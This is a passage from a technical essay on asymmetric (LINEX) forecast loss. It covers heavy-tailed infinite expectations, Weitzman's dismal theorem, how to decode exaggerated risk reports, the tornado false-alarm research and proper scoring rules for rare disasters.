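[1 + (y − μ)²/(nS²)]^(−(n + 1)/2)

This is a Student-t distribution with n degrees of freedom. If the hydrologist also has to estimate the mean, the degrees of freedom fall to n − 1. *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009) uses this second case as an illustration. A Student-t distribution with many degrees of freedom is almost identical to a normal one near the centre, but its tail follows a power law.

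The crests that cause the failure can be extremely unlikely. If the estimated standard deviation is 1 metre, the record is 50 years long and a is 1 per metre, the product of exp(y) and the density peaks at 1 metre above the average crest, falls until 50 metres above it, then rises without limit. The hydrologist's distribution gives a crest more than 50 metres above average a probability of about 10^−44. No flood record contains evidence about events that rare, so the test fails because of the mathematical form of the prior and the normal model.

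### Neurotic breakdown in control theory

Engineers found the same threshold in a different problem. Whittle (1981), in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*, studied how to steer a system that random disturbances keep pushing off course. The usual method minimises the expected cost C. Whittle, generalising earlier work by Jacobson, replaced this with an exponential criterion, which for a cautious controller amounts to minimising

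(1/θ) log E[exp(θC)]

This is the LINEX formula with C as the outcome and θ as the asymmetry parameter. If θ is too large, the criterion is infinite whatever the controller does, which Whittle called "neurotic breakdown".

The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive Utility* (2023) take an example from Whittle with a single step. An object is a distance x from its target, and the controller moves it by u. A disturbance w, normal with mean zero and variance Σ, then shifts it again. The cost is

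C = ½[Ru² + S(x − u + w)²]

where R sets the cost of the movement and S the cost of missing the target. The squared disturbance contributes ½Sw² to the cost. Squaring a normal variable makes its tail heavier: the probability that this part exceeds c falls approximately as exp(−c/(SΣ)). It therefore behaves like an exponential outcome with rate 1/(SΣ), and the criterion is finite only if

θ < 1/(SΣ)

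Doubling the standard deviation of the disturbance cuts this critical value to a quarter. If the object would otherwise land exactly on target, the disturbance adds −(1/(2θ)) log(1 − θSΣ) to the criterion, which is half the value for an exponential distribution with λ = 1/(SΣ). The controller cannot avoid the breakdown by choosing a different u, because the disturbance comes after the movement and its tail does not depend on the movement.

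The notes place the breakdown at a higher value, (1/Σ)(1/S + 1/R), where their formula for the best movement becomes infinite. But that formula assumes θ is below 1/(SΣ), and the expectation is already infinite at that higher value. The general condition in Stanford's *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator*, a set of course slides, gives the lower threshold. For a system with several steps, the slides require a matrix version of the same inequality to hold at every step.

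Below the threshold, the exponential criterion can be useful. In the slides' example, raising the parameter from 0 to 2 increased the average cost by about 20%, from 0.320 to 0.386, and reduced the standard deviation of the cost by about 10%. A controller might reasonably accept that trade-off. Above the threshold, the criterion can no longer be used to tell good steering from bad.

### The dismal theorem

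Weitzman's 2009 paper applies the same integral to the economics of climate change. Let present consumption be 1 and future consumption, after climate damage, be C. Write G for log C, the growth of consumption. Weitzman assumes that an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much. The amount of present consumption that people would give up for one guaranteed unit in the future is then

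β E[exp(−ηG)]

where β is a discount for time. This is the LINEX expectation with the fall in log consumption, −G, as the outcome and η as the asymmetry parameter.

If growth is normal with known variance, the expectation is finite and gives a formula economists use routinely. If they have to learn the variance from data under the standard prior, growth has a Student-t distribution and the price of the guaranteed unit is infinite. Weitzman shows that the same problem arises for almost any distribution of unknown scale, for any prior proportional to a power of that scale, and after any finite number of observations.

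Weitzman credits this kind of example to the economist John Geweke. Geweke's *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001) uses the same utility function, which has constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), and calls the existence of expected utility "fragile". According to *On the stability of the CRRA utility under high degrees of uncertainty* (Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues, 2011), Geweke showed that expected utility does not exist if the logarithm of consumption has a Student-t distribution, or if consumption is lognormal and people learn its parameters by Bayesian updating. Whether expected utility exists in an economic model can therefore depend on small differences in assumptions that data may be unable to distinguish.

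To get a finite answer, Weitzman puts a floor D under consumption, below which society in effect dies. The floor depends on V, the rate at which people would trade consumption for a lower probability of death, measured in multiples of present consumption:

D = [1 + (η − 1)V]^(−1/(η − 1))

With η = 2 this is 1/(1 + V). Weitzman takes V to be about 100 for an individual life, which puts the floor at about 1% of present consumption. V would presumably be much larger for civilisation, or for life on Earth. The dismal theorem is that the price of guaranteed future consumption grows without limit as V does. This is because the probability of a disaster falls as a power of its scale, while the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially with that scale.

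The theorem concerns a limit, so its practical importance depends on how much the answer varies across plausible values of V. Weitzman gives an example in which η is 2, V is 1,000 and a life-ending catastrophe has a probability of 0.005. Utility is 1 + V − 1/C if society survives, where C is consumption, and zero if it does not. Utility is 1,000 without the risk, and expected utility is 995 with it. Consumption could fall to one sixth of its initial level before utility fell to 995, so people would give up about 83% of their consumption to remove the risk. The same calculation gives 33% if V is 100 and 98% if V is 10,000. These answers are all finite but would support very different policies.

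### The objections, and what a bound does

William Nordhaus, whose models Weitzman was criticising, accepts that standard cost-benefit analysis cannot be applied when the theorem's conditions hold, but replies that they hold only in limited circumstances (Nordhaus 2010). One condition is a utility function in which the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. According to Weitzman, Nordhaus objected to the extreme results this function can produce, and argued that people could learn how severe warming would be and correct course in time.

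Christopher Costello and colleagues argued that the planet cannot warm without limit, and that an upper bound on temperature makes the integral finite. Robert Pindyck, who debated the theorem with Nordhaus and Weitzman in a 2011 symposium, argued that if the value of an extra unit of consumption is bounded, a heavy tail does not necessarily justify more spending than a thin one.

Weitzman agreed that the infinity is easy to remove. An economist can change the utility function, truncate the distribution or choose a prior that makes large variances very unlikely. But each change replaces infinity with a finite number that may be very large and may depend on details nobody knows how to set. He also pointed out that Nordhaus used the same utility function. Weitzman replied to the argument about learning that about 35% of any carbon dioxide added to the atmosphere is still there after 100 years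 and about 20% after 1,000, so a late correction might not work. He allowed an exception for cases where strong prior knowledge limits total damage, such as a risk that affects only a small part of someone's wealth.

The river example shows how much the optimal forecast depends on the bound. Suppose again that the average crest is 5 metres, the estimated standard deviation is 1 metre and a is 1 per metre. A hydrologist who ignored the uncertainty in the variance would report 5.5 metres. The table gives the optimal forecasts when the hydrologist uses the Student-t distribution but treats any crest above a chosen maximum as equal to that maximum.

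| Highest crest allowed (metres) | Forecast from 5 years of records (metres) | Forecast from 50 years of records (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.96 | 5.53 |
| 15 | 6.85 | 5.53 |
| 25 | 12.56 | 5.53 |
| 105 | 84.3 | 5.53 |

With 50 years of records, the forecast is the same to the nearest centimetre for every bound in the table. The hydrologist can ignore the failed test, because no river on Earth could reach the crests that make it fail. With 5 years of records, the bound almost determines the forecast. Raising the bound from 15 to 25 metres nearly doubles the forecast, although the hydrologist considers crests in that range very unlikely.

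Capping the loss has a similar effect. Suppose b is 1 and the loss cannot exceed a million units, roughly the LINEX loss from underpredicting by 14 metres. With 5 years of records and no limit on the crest, the optimal forecast is about 11 metres. With a cap of a billion units, the optimal forecast is about 45 metres. With 50 years of records, it is 5.53 metres under either cap.

These results partly support both sides. Weitzman proves that for any fixed floor under consumption, the answer converges to the true one as data accumulate, which happens in the 50-year column. But the amount of data needed depends on the floor, and for any amount of data, a low enough floor will dominate the answer. So an infinite expectation shows that some bound is necessary, but not whether the choice of bound matters. A forecaster can check that by repeating the calculation with several bounds. Weitzman thought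 there was little evidence about extreme climate change but plenty about asteroid strikes, because astronomers know a lot about orbits and past collisions.

The example also supports Pindyck's point. If crests cannot exceed 15 metres, the heavy-tailed distribution from 5 years of records gives a forecast of 6.85 metres, while a normal distribution with the same mean and a known standard deviation of 2 metres gives 7 metres. The normal distribution has a thinner tail but puts more probability on crests of 8 or 9 metres, which matter more once crests above 15 metres are ruled out.

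Ñíguez and colleagues instead propose replacing the Student-t distribution with a normal density multiplied by a polynomial. This distribution can be skewed and can have more extreme values than a normal distribution, but it still passes the test at every a because its tail is eventually close to a normal one. Like a bound, this tail shape is an assumption about outcomes far beyond the data.

### Why simulation hides the failure

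Many forecasters would estimate E[exp(aY)] by simulation or from historical data. Given N draws Y₁ to Y_N, the sample estimate of the optimal forecast is

(1/a) log[(exp(aY₁) + … + exp(aY_N))/N]

The estimate from N draws is always finite, even if the true expectation is infinite. If M is the largest draw, the sum of exp(ax) over the draws x is between exp(aM) and N exp(aM), so the estimate lies between M − (log N)/a and M. With 10,000 draws and a equal to 1 per metre, the estimate is at most about 9.2 metres below the largest draw.

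When the test fails, the estimate depends mainly on the number of simulated draws. For the exponential distribution with a mean of 1 metre and a = 2 per metre, twice the critical value, the median estimate is about 4.1 metres with a thousand draws, 7.5 metres with a million and 11 metres with a billion. An analyst who doubled the number of draws to check the result would usually see it change by about a third of a metre, which is easy to mistake for random variation.

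A simulation can also look stable when no optimal forecast exists. In the 50-year river example, an analyst would need around 10^44 draws to have a good chance of seeing one crest more than 50 metres above average, so every feasible simulation will give about 5.53 metres. That is the right answer for any realistic bound, but only the mathematical form of the tail, not a simulation, can show that the unbounded problem has no answer.

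Passing the test does not make a sample estimate reliable. The logarithm is a concave function, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the sample estimate over repeated samples is below the true value. Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, show how serious this can be for an insurer. The insurer covers a loss with a gamma distribution of shape 10 and scale 0.24, which has a mean of 2.4. The lowest premium that a risk-averse insurer would accept is the same as the optimal LINEX forecast of the loss:

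premium = −(10/a) log(1 − 0.24a)

An optimal forecast exists only when a is below 1/0.24, or about 4.17. The table gives the exact premiums for the values of a that Sadana and colleagues tested and two values closer to this limit.

| a | Exact premium |
|---|---|
| 0 (the mean) | 2.40 |
| 0.5 | 2.56 |
| 1 | 2.74 |
| 1.5 | 2.98 |
| 2 | 3.27 |
| 3 | 4.24 |
| 4 | 8.05 |

Sadana and colleagues estimated the premium from samples of 50, 100, 200 and 500 losses, repeating each experiment 10,000 times. The more risk-averse insurers significantly underestimated the premium, even with 500 losses. At a = 2, half of E[exp(aY)] comes from losses above about 4.5, but only about 1.1% of losses are that large, so a sample of 50 has a 57% chance of containing none. An insurer who relied on such a sample would usually charge too little and couldn't detect the mistake from the records.

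In another experiment, they drew 10,000 losses at a time from a mixture of five normal distributions, which passes the test at every a. At a = 3, several standard estimators still fell well short for the two riskier of three projects. One was the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the data and so can't produce a loss larger than the largest observed. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which sets aside one observation at a time, gave estimates that were too low in more than 75% of trials but too high on average, because a few very large estimates pulled up the average.

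To correct the bias, Sadana and colleagues fit a distribution to the data, with special attention to the largest losses. They then draw many samples from the fitted distribution, measure how far the sample estimates typically fall below that distribution's known true value, and add that amount to the original estimate. One version greatly reduced the bias, but another, based on extreme-value theory, overcorrected. The method assumes that the expectation would remain finite if a were somewhat more than doubled. In the gamma example, this holds only for a below about 2.08, so a forecaster still has to check the tail before applying the correction.

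## What a reader can learn from an extreme forecast

Suppose an engineer announces a 54% chance that a dam will fail this year, and the town council knows that the engineer faces a much larger penalty for guessing too low than for guessing too high. Under LINEX loss, the forecast is still informative for every finite value of the asymmetry parameter a, even though the engineer had a reason to announce a high number whatever the inspection found. If the council knows a, it can work out exactly what the engineer believes.

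### Working backwards from the report

For a yes-or-no event, the optimal forecast is r = (1/a) log(1 − p + p exp(a)). Solving for p gives

p = (exp(ar) − 1) / (exp(a) − 1)

If a is 10 and the report is 0.54, the numerator is about 220 and the denominator about 22,000, so the engineer believes the chance of failure is about 1%. Each report corresponds to exactly one value of p, because a higher p always produces a higher report.

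Under asymmetric squared error, the council can recover the engineer's probability by dividing the reported odds by the penalty ratio R. If R is 1,000, a report of 0.91 corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1, and dividing by 1,000 gives odds of about 1 to 99, or a probability of 1%. Asymmetric absolute error doesn't allow this, because the optimal report is 0 or 1 for almost every belief. The council then learns only whether the engineer's probability is above 1/(1 + R). If R is 99, a report of 1 shows that the engineer puts the chance of failure above 1%, but not whether it is 2% or 90%.

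When the outcome can take many values, a reader cannot work out the forecaster's whole distribution from one number. If a is 1 per metre, a forecast that a river will crest at 7 metres fits a normal distribution with a mean of 5 metres and a standard deviation of 2 metres, but also one with a mean of 6.5 metres and a standard deviation of 1 metre. The same problem arises without unequal penalties, since a forecast of the mean doesn't indicate the spread either.

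In the limit of large a, the report for the dam is 1 for every positive p, so the council learns only that the engineer considers failure possible. At any finite a, the report still depends on p, but in practice readers can lose the information about p long before the limit.

### Rounding

Suppose the engineer believes p is 1% and rounds the report to a whole percentage. The table shows which beliefs would produce the same published number.

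| Asymmetry | Exact report | Published report | Beliefs that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reports belief) | 0.010 | 1% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| a = 10 | 0.540 | 54% | 0.95% to 1.05% |
| a = 100 | 0.954 | 95% | 0.41% to 1.1% |
| a = 1,000 | 0.9954 | 100% | 0.67% to 100% |

When a is 10, the council learns more about this small probability than it would from an engineer who reported beliefs directly. Near p = 1%, the report changes about ten times as fast as the belief, so rounding loses less information. When a is 1,000, rounding removes nearly all the information about beliefs above 0.67%.

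Asymmetric squared error reaches this point at much smaller cost ratios. The next table uses R = 1,000,000.

| Engineer's belief | Exact report | Published report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50.0% | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90.9% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.0% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.90% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.9901% | 100% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.9999% | 100% |

The engineer publishes 100% for every belief above about 0.02%. Published numbers from 1% to 99% all correspond to beliefs between about 5 in a billion and 0.02%. This scale would suit someone who monitors extremely rare failures, but it cannot distinguish a 1% chance that a dam will fail from a 50% chance. Each extra decimal place raises the 0.02% limit about tenfold, to 0.2% with one decimal place and 2% with two. The engineer would therefore have to publish 99.99% rather than 100% to show that the risk is about 1%, and few readers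 would guess that the difference mattered.

### Not knowing the penalty

To infer a forecaster's belief from a report, the council needs to know the value of *a*, but forecasters seldom publish their loss functions. A report of 0.54 is consistent with very different beliefs, depending on *a*.

| If a is | The engineer believes p is |
|---|---|
| 0.32 | 50% |
| 1 | 42% |
| 5 | 9.4% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
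| 20 | 0.01% |

Even if the council knows that a is between 5 and 10, a report of 0.54 only narrows p down to between 1% and 9.4%. If the council knows nothing about a, it can still put an upper limit on p, because the optimal LINEX forecast is never below the forecaster's expectation. A report of 0.54 therefore shows that the engineer's probability is at most 54%. A report of 0.98 gives an upper limit of 98%, which rules out very little.

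A track record would help. If the engineer had reported 54% for a thousand similar dams and ten had failed, the council could infer that 54% meant about 1% and solve for a. This is close to Zellner's suggestion for estimating a from past errors. This method works for forecasts of rain or frost, but most catastrophes are too rare to provide a record.

The council could also ask for more forecasts. Liebrich and Wang (2026), in *Eliciting Reference Measures of Law-Invariant Functionals*, consider a regulator who sees a bank's risk estimates for a large set of investments but doesn't know the probability model behind them, perhaps because the bank hasn't disclosed it truthfully. They prove that if the estimates are values of the entropic risk measure, which are optimal LINEX forecasts, the regulator can work out the underlying probabilities from them, even without knowing *a*.

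Their argument relies on LINEX loss being close to squared error when errors are small, so the optimal forecast of a tiny fraction of an outcome is close to the same fraction of its mean. Suppose the engineer codes the dam's failure as 0.001 instead of 1. With p = 1% and a = 10, the optimal forecast is about 0.00001005. A reader can multiply this by 1,000 to get 1.005%, which is nearly the engineer's belief, without knowing a. Similarly, an insurer who dislikes risk will cover a thousandth of a large loss for little more than a thousandth of the expected loss.

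This procedure reveals p but not a. Liebrich and Wang show that forecasts of yes-or-no events reveal both. They divide an event into many unlikely pieces and add up the forecasts for the pieces. If the dam has a 1% chance of failure and a is 10, the forecast for failure as a single event is 0.54. If failure is divided into 10 equally likely ways of failing, the forecasts add up to 3.1, and with 1,000 ways they add up to 19.9. The total approaches p(exp(a) − 1)/a, which is 22.0 here. Dividing up everything that could happen, including the dam's survival, gives a total that approaches (exp(a) − 1)/a, or about 2,203. The first limit divided by the second is p, and the second alone determines a.

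A council could use a simpler version of this idea with three reports. The formula for p implies that exp(ar) − 1 is proportional to p, and the probabilities of two causes that can't both occur add up. If r₁ and r₂ are the reports for failure by overtopping and failure of the foundations, and r is the report for failure by either cause, then

exp(ar₁) + exp(ar₂) = exp(ar) + 1

The council can solve for a from the three reports. Suppose the engineer reports 0.489 for overtopping, 0.449 for the foundations and 0.540 for either. Then a ≈ 10, and the probabilities are 0.6%, 0.4% and 1%. If the engineer had instead reported 0.335, 0.227 and 0.540, a would be about 0.32 and the probabilities would be 30%, 20% and 50%. The more the sum of the separate reports exceeds the combined report, the larger a must be. This only works if the engineer uses the same a and consistent probabilities for all three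 reports. That is hard to do without a written loss function, which the engineer may not have.

Liebrich and Wang describe their results as purely theoretical and offer no algorithm for applying them. They assume that any event can be divided into arbitrarily unlikely pieces, and give an example with only two possible states in which their general theorem fails.

Other measures give less information about an event's probability. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, conditional value at risk at level 0.99 equals 100p if p is below 1%, and 1 otherwise. A reader could still recover a probability of 5% by dividing the event into ten equally likely causes. Each cause would have a probability of 0.5% and therefore a value of 0.5. The values would add up to 5, and dividing by 100 gives 5%.

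Probabilities are harder to recover from percentiles, because a percentile of a yes-or-no event is always 0 or 1, and the general method recovers nothing from those values. Liebrich and Wang solve this by comparing the report for a combined event with the reports for its parts. Suppose a forecaster reports 1 for any event with a probability above 1%. If the forecaster reports 0 for a flood and 0 for an earthquake but 1 for "flood or earthquake", the two probabilities must add up to more than 1%, so the likelier of the two must have a probability above 0.5%. Similar comparisons between less likely events find those above 0.25%, then 0.125%, and so on. With enough events, a reader can reconstruct all the probabilities this way.

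As the penalty for underestimation grows without limit, the LINEX forecast approaches the highest possible outcome, which is the percentile at level 1. Many different sets of probabilities give the same highest possible outcomes, so a reader who had the limiting forecast for every event would learn which events the forecaster considers possible but not how likely they are.

### When the forecaster wants to influence the reader

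So far the engineer has minimised a penalty on the forecast itself, with no reason to care how the council interprets it. A forecaster who wants readers to act will anticipate their corrections. If the council always reads a forecast of 54% as a 1% risk, an engineer who wants it to prepare for a 54% risk will announce a much higher number. The council will then correct by more, and the engineer will have a reason to exaggerate further.

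Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their leading example, a sender knows a number that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action. The receiver wants the action to equal the number, and the sender wants it to be higher by a fixed bias b. Each loses the square of the distance between the action and the one they wanted. Both know b, but the receiver can't correct for the bias by subtracting b, because the sender would expect this and adjust the message to offset it.

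They can still communicate roughly if the sender's bias is small. Suppose the sender says "low" for numbers below a cutoff x and "high" for numbers above it. The receiver responds with the middle of the range, which is x/2 or (1 + x)/2. A sender whose number is exactly x must be indifferent between the two responses, so the action that sender wants, x + b, must lie halfway between them:

x + b = (1 + 2x)/4

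This gives x = 1/2 − 2b. With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and the receiver learns whether the number is above or below it. The cutoff falls to zero as b approaches 1/4. Once b reaches 1/4, the sender has no reason to say "low" for any number, so no message can be informative, and the receiver does best to ignore the sender and choose 0.5.

In this model the sender's bias is the same for every number, including 0, whereas a LINEX forecaster who is certain that the dam is safe wants the council to believe exactly that. The model's threshold therefore can't be converted into a value of a. Suppose instead that the engineer has LINEX loss over the council's action and the rest of the model stays the same, with p as the number. A two-message code then works at every finite a, but its cutoff falls quickly, from 26% at a = 1 to 1.2% at a = 5 and 0.018% at a = 10. At a = 10, a council that hears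 "high" learns only that the engineer's probability is above 0.018%, and a code with more messages would only subdivide the probabilities below that. If the engineer cared only about a penalty on the report, the council could recover the probability exactly at the same a.

The forecaster's motive matters as much as the penalty. If the forecaster is minimising a known loss, a reader can work out from the forecast what the forecaster believes. This may not work if the forecaster is trying to get the reader to do something, as people who issue public warnings usually are.

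### How people respond to frequent warnings

A warning is a forecast with two possible values, and a forecaster who fears a missed disaster more than a false alarm will issue one at a fairly low probability. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that about 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. If the forecasters' probabilities are accurate and they warn whenever the probability passes a fixed threshold, that threshold can't be above about 25%. Under asymmetric absolute error, this implies that the penalty for a missed tornado is at least about three times the penalty for a false alarm. A reader can therefore treat a typical warning as about a one-in-four chance of a tornado.

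Most people don't seem to make this correction. Lim and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States in 2016. On average, respondents thought 39% of local tornado warnings were false alarms, but the average in their counties was about 87%. Their estimates were almost uncorrelated with the actual ratios. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people to rate how often false alarms occurred, from 1 ("never") to 10. About 65% answered 1 or 2, although most of the areas had false-alarm ratios above 50%.

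People might respond to false alarms even if they can't estimate how common they are. The economists Simmons and Sutter tested this indirectly in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), using US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They compared casualties in areas with different false-alarm ratios, controlling for factors such as the tornado's strength and the length of advance warning. A false-alarm ratio one standard deviation higher went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. They also found that false alarms and warning times had effects of about the same size, and concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

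Simmons and Sutter had no data on what people did when they heard a warning, so areas with many false alarms might have had more casualties for some other reason. Trainor and colleagues interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning and asked what they had done. They estimated that each ten-point rise in a county's false-alarm ratio was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, but they urged caution about the result and called for research to corroborate it. People's own impressions of the false-alarm ratio did not predict their behaviour. False alarms seem unlikely to discourage people who haven't noticed them, unless the effect works through something like habit or the behaviour of neighbours. Earlier research on hurricanes and floods had mostly found no such effect.

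Lim and colleagues also found that neither the actual false-alarm ratio in a respondent's county nor the number of warnings predicted whether that person reported taking action. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report taking action. 58% of respondents agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% agreed that it would make them second-guess future warnings.

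Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. If the coefficient in Trainor and colleagues' study held across the whole range, moving from no false alarms to nothing but false alarms would cut the odds of action by about 86%. Lim and colleagues' estimates are imprecise, but a fall that large is well outside their margin of error. Differences in method may explain more. Trainor and colleagues asked about a recent event, while the later surveys asked people to remember further back, in a region where almost every county had a high false-alarm ratio. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where none of the warnings had been followed by an observed tornado.

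A laboratory experiment avoids some of these problems because the researchers control the warnings. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), 354 psychology students played the manager of a company that salts roads. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000. Missing a freeze thus cost $4,000 more than salting, and salting unnecessarily wasted $1,000. With this cost ratio of 4, salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%.

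Most participants received advice from a computer program, and the researchers varied the probability at which the program recommended salting. At a threshold of 10%, the program behaved like a forecaster with a cost ratio of 9 advising a client whose ratio was 4, and it recommended salting on 56 of 60 nights. The table gives the average expected cost of participants' decisions.

| Advice | False alarms | Expected cost per night |
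|---|---|---|
| None | – | $1,084 |
| Salt at 10% or above | 38 of 56 | $1,084 |
| Salt at 20% or above | 29 of 45 | $1,050 |
| Salt at 20% or above, with the probability | 29 of 45 | $991 |

Participants who received the near-constant recommendation did no better on average than those who received no advice. They could have done much better by following it every night, which would have cost them about $963. Following the 20% advice every night would have cost $920. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly improve results, but adding the probability of freezing did.

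Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that the researchers considered the effect of false alarms moderate. They tested a small difference in false alarms, which made up 68% of recommendations at the 10% threshold and 64% at the 20% threshold. A student playing for a small prize also has much less at stake than someone deciding whether to shelter from a tornado.

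Knowing how a forecaster sets the threshold may not help people much. In an earlier version of the task, some participants read an explanation of exactly how the program compared the cost of salting with the penalty. They did not trust the advice significantly more or make significantly better decisions than participants who saw only the advice. The council in the dam example would need the same kind of explanation to decode the engineer's report, and would have to do a harder calculation. The students did better when they saw the probability itself.

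Since 2012, US forecasters have put more emphasis on reducing false tornado alarms, according to Lim and colleagues. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that a higher threshold for warnings leads forecasters to miss more tornadoes and give residents less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit despite these risks.

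### A scale stuck near the top

The colour-coded terror alert that the United States introduced in March 2002 had five levels, from green for a low risk of attack through blue, yellow and orange to red. Officials reportedly never used green or blue. The national level moved between yellow and orange, and the government used red only once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain.

The officials who set the level had good reason to fear underestimating the threat. An attack under a green alert would have been a lasting embarrassment, while an unnecessary yellow alert did them little harm. If they never expected to use the two lowest levels, a yellow alert could mean anything from a negligible threat to a substantial one. The public could still infer from a change from yellow to orange that officials had become more worried, but not how worried they had been before.

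The missing colours don't prove that officials exaggerated. Throughout the period, the threat may have been above the level blue was meant to describe, and attacks were too infrequent for the public to check the scale against them. The government replaced the scale in April 2011 with alerts about particular threats, each with an expiry date.

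## Choosing a penalty that keeps the forecast useful

Many of the problems described so far come from using one number to express both how likely an outcome is and how bad each kind of mistake would be. A forecaster can often avoid them by publishing the probability and letting the people affected by mistakes judge how bad each kind would be. When readers need a single cautious number, the forecaster has to choose a penalty, and should check how it changes that number before publishing it.

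### Decide whether readers need a single number

In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) argues that forecasts should be probability distributions, but accepts that decisions, reporting rules and tradition often call for a single number. The case for publishing probabilities is strongest when readers face different losses from the same error.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors have no agreed level of risk at which tamoxifen is worth taking to prevent breast cancer. The historical threshold is 1.66%, some of the literature uses 2%, and the US Preventive Services Task Force now recommends 3%. A doctor who prescribes the drug whenever the risk is above t is implicitly counting a missed case as (1 − t)/t times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, so these thresholds imply ratios of about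 59, 49 and 32.

A doctor who knows that a woman's risk is 2.5% can apply any of the three thresholds. But if the forecaster first adds caution by using LINEX loss with a cost ratio R of 10, a woman whose risk is 1% gets a forecast of 7.2%. That is above all three thresholds, so every doctor would prescribe the drug, even though her actual risk is below all three. She takes the drug because the forecaster and the doctor have both allowed for the cost of missing a cancer.

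For a quantity such as a river's crest, the forecaster can publish the chance that it will exceed each of several heights. A campsite owner and a hospital manager can then prepare for different heights.

### Score probabilities with a proper rule

Whoever pays for the forecasts may still want to penalise underestimates of a catastrophe more heavily. A proper scoring rule can do this without giving the forecaster a reason to exaggerate.

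A reader might act whenever the reported probability is above a threshold t, losing t by acting unnecessarily and 1 − t by failing to act before a catastrophe. An honest report gives this reader the lowest expected loss. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, explain that proper rules for yes-or-no events are sums of such losses over readers with different thresholds. Squared error gives every threshold the same weight. A sponsor can weight some thresholds more heavily, and the honest report is still best because it is best for each reader separately.

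The weights must depend on the thresholds rather than on the reports. Sharma (2026) warns in an AI-assisted preprint, *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, that multiplying squared error by a weight that depends on the report does not generally produce a proper rule. Suppose squared errors count ten times as much when the report is below 5%. An engineer who believes the risk is 4% expects a loss of 0.384 from reporting 4% and 0.0385 from reporting 5%. Anyone who believes the risk is between about 0.03% and 5% would minimize their expected loss by reporting 5%.

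Robert Winkler's *Evaluating Probabilities* (1994) developed a family of asymmetric rules that avoid this problem. They use a baseline probability c, such as the historical frequency of the event. Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini (2020), in *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting*, give the formula for the quadratic version. A report r scores

[(1 − c)² − (1 − r)²]/T if the event happens, and

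[c² − r²]/T if it does not,

where T is c² for reports up to c and (1 − c)² for reports above it. Higher scores are better. Reporting the baseline always scores 0, and a perfect forecast scores 1.

Suppose that 1% of similar dams fail each year, so c is 1%, and an engineer believes that this dam's risk is 2%.

| Report | Score if the dam fails | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
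| 0.5% | −99.25 | 0.75 | −1.25 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.0201 | −0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| 3.5% | 0.0499 | −0.0011 | −0.0001 |

Reporting 1.5 points too low is far more costly than reporting 1.5 points too high, but 2% is still the best report. To see why, let p be the engineer's belief. The expected score works out as

[(p − c)² − (r − p)²]/T

If the report is on the same side of the baseline as the belief, T is constant and the expected score is highest at r = p, where it is positive. A report on the other side of the baseline is further from p than c is, so its expected score is negative. An honest report therefore still has the highest expected score when T is changed to penalize one kind of mistake much more heavily.

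With c at 1%, thresholds below 1% get 9,801 times as much weight as thresholds above it. The rule therefore suits readers who would act on probabilities below 1%, because a missed failure would be more than 99 times as bad for them as a false alarm. If readers act at 2% or 3%, the sponsor should choose a higher c. Winkler tested the rule on rain forecasts for 20 US cities between 1966 and 1983. Using each city's own baseline makes scores from dry and wet places easier to compare. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) points out that his scores are proper, unlike the skill scores commonly used for such comparisons.

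The table also shows that the engineer gains only about 0.0002 points by reporting 2% instead of 3.5%, which may not outweigh the fear of public blame. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes a milder rule for rare disasters such as earthquakes. The forecaster receives 1 − r, plus log r (a negative number) if the disaster happens. The expected score is 1 − r + p log r, which is highest at r = p. Under this rule, the engineer loses about 0.013 points by reporting 0.5% instead of 2%, and about 0.004 by reporting 3.5%. The sponsor has to forbid reports of exactly zero, because the penalty would be infinite if the disaster happened.

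MacKay also warns that any payment must be proportional to the score. A bonus for passing a target score gives forecasters a reason to gamble on extreme reports, even if the scoring rule is proper.

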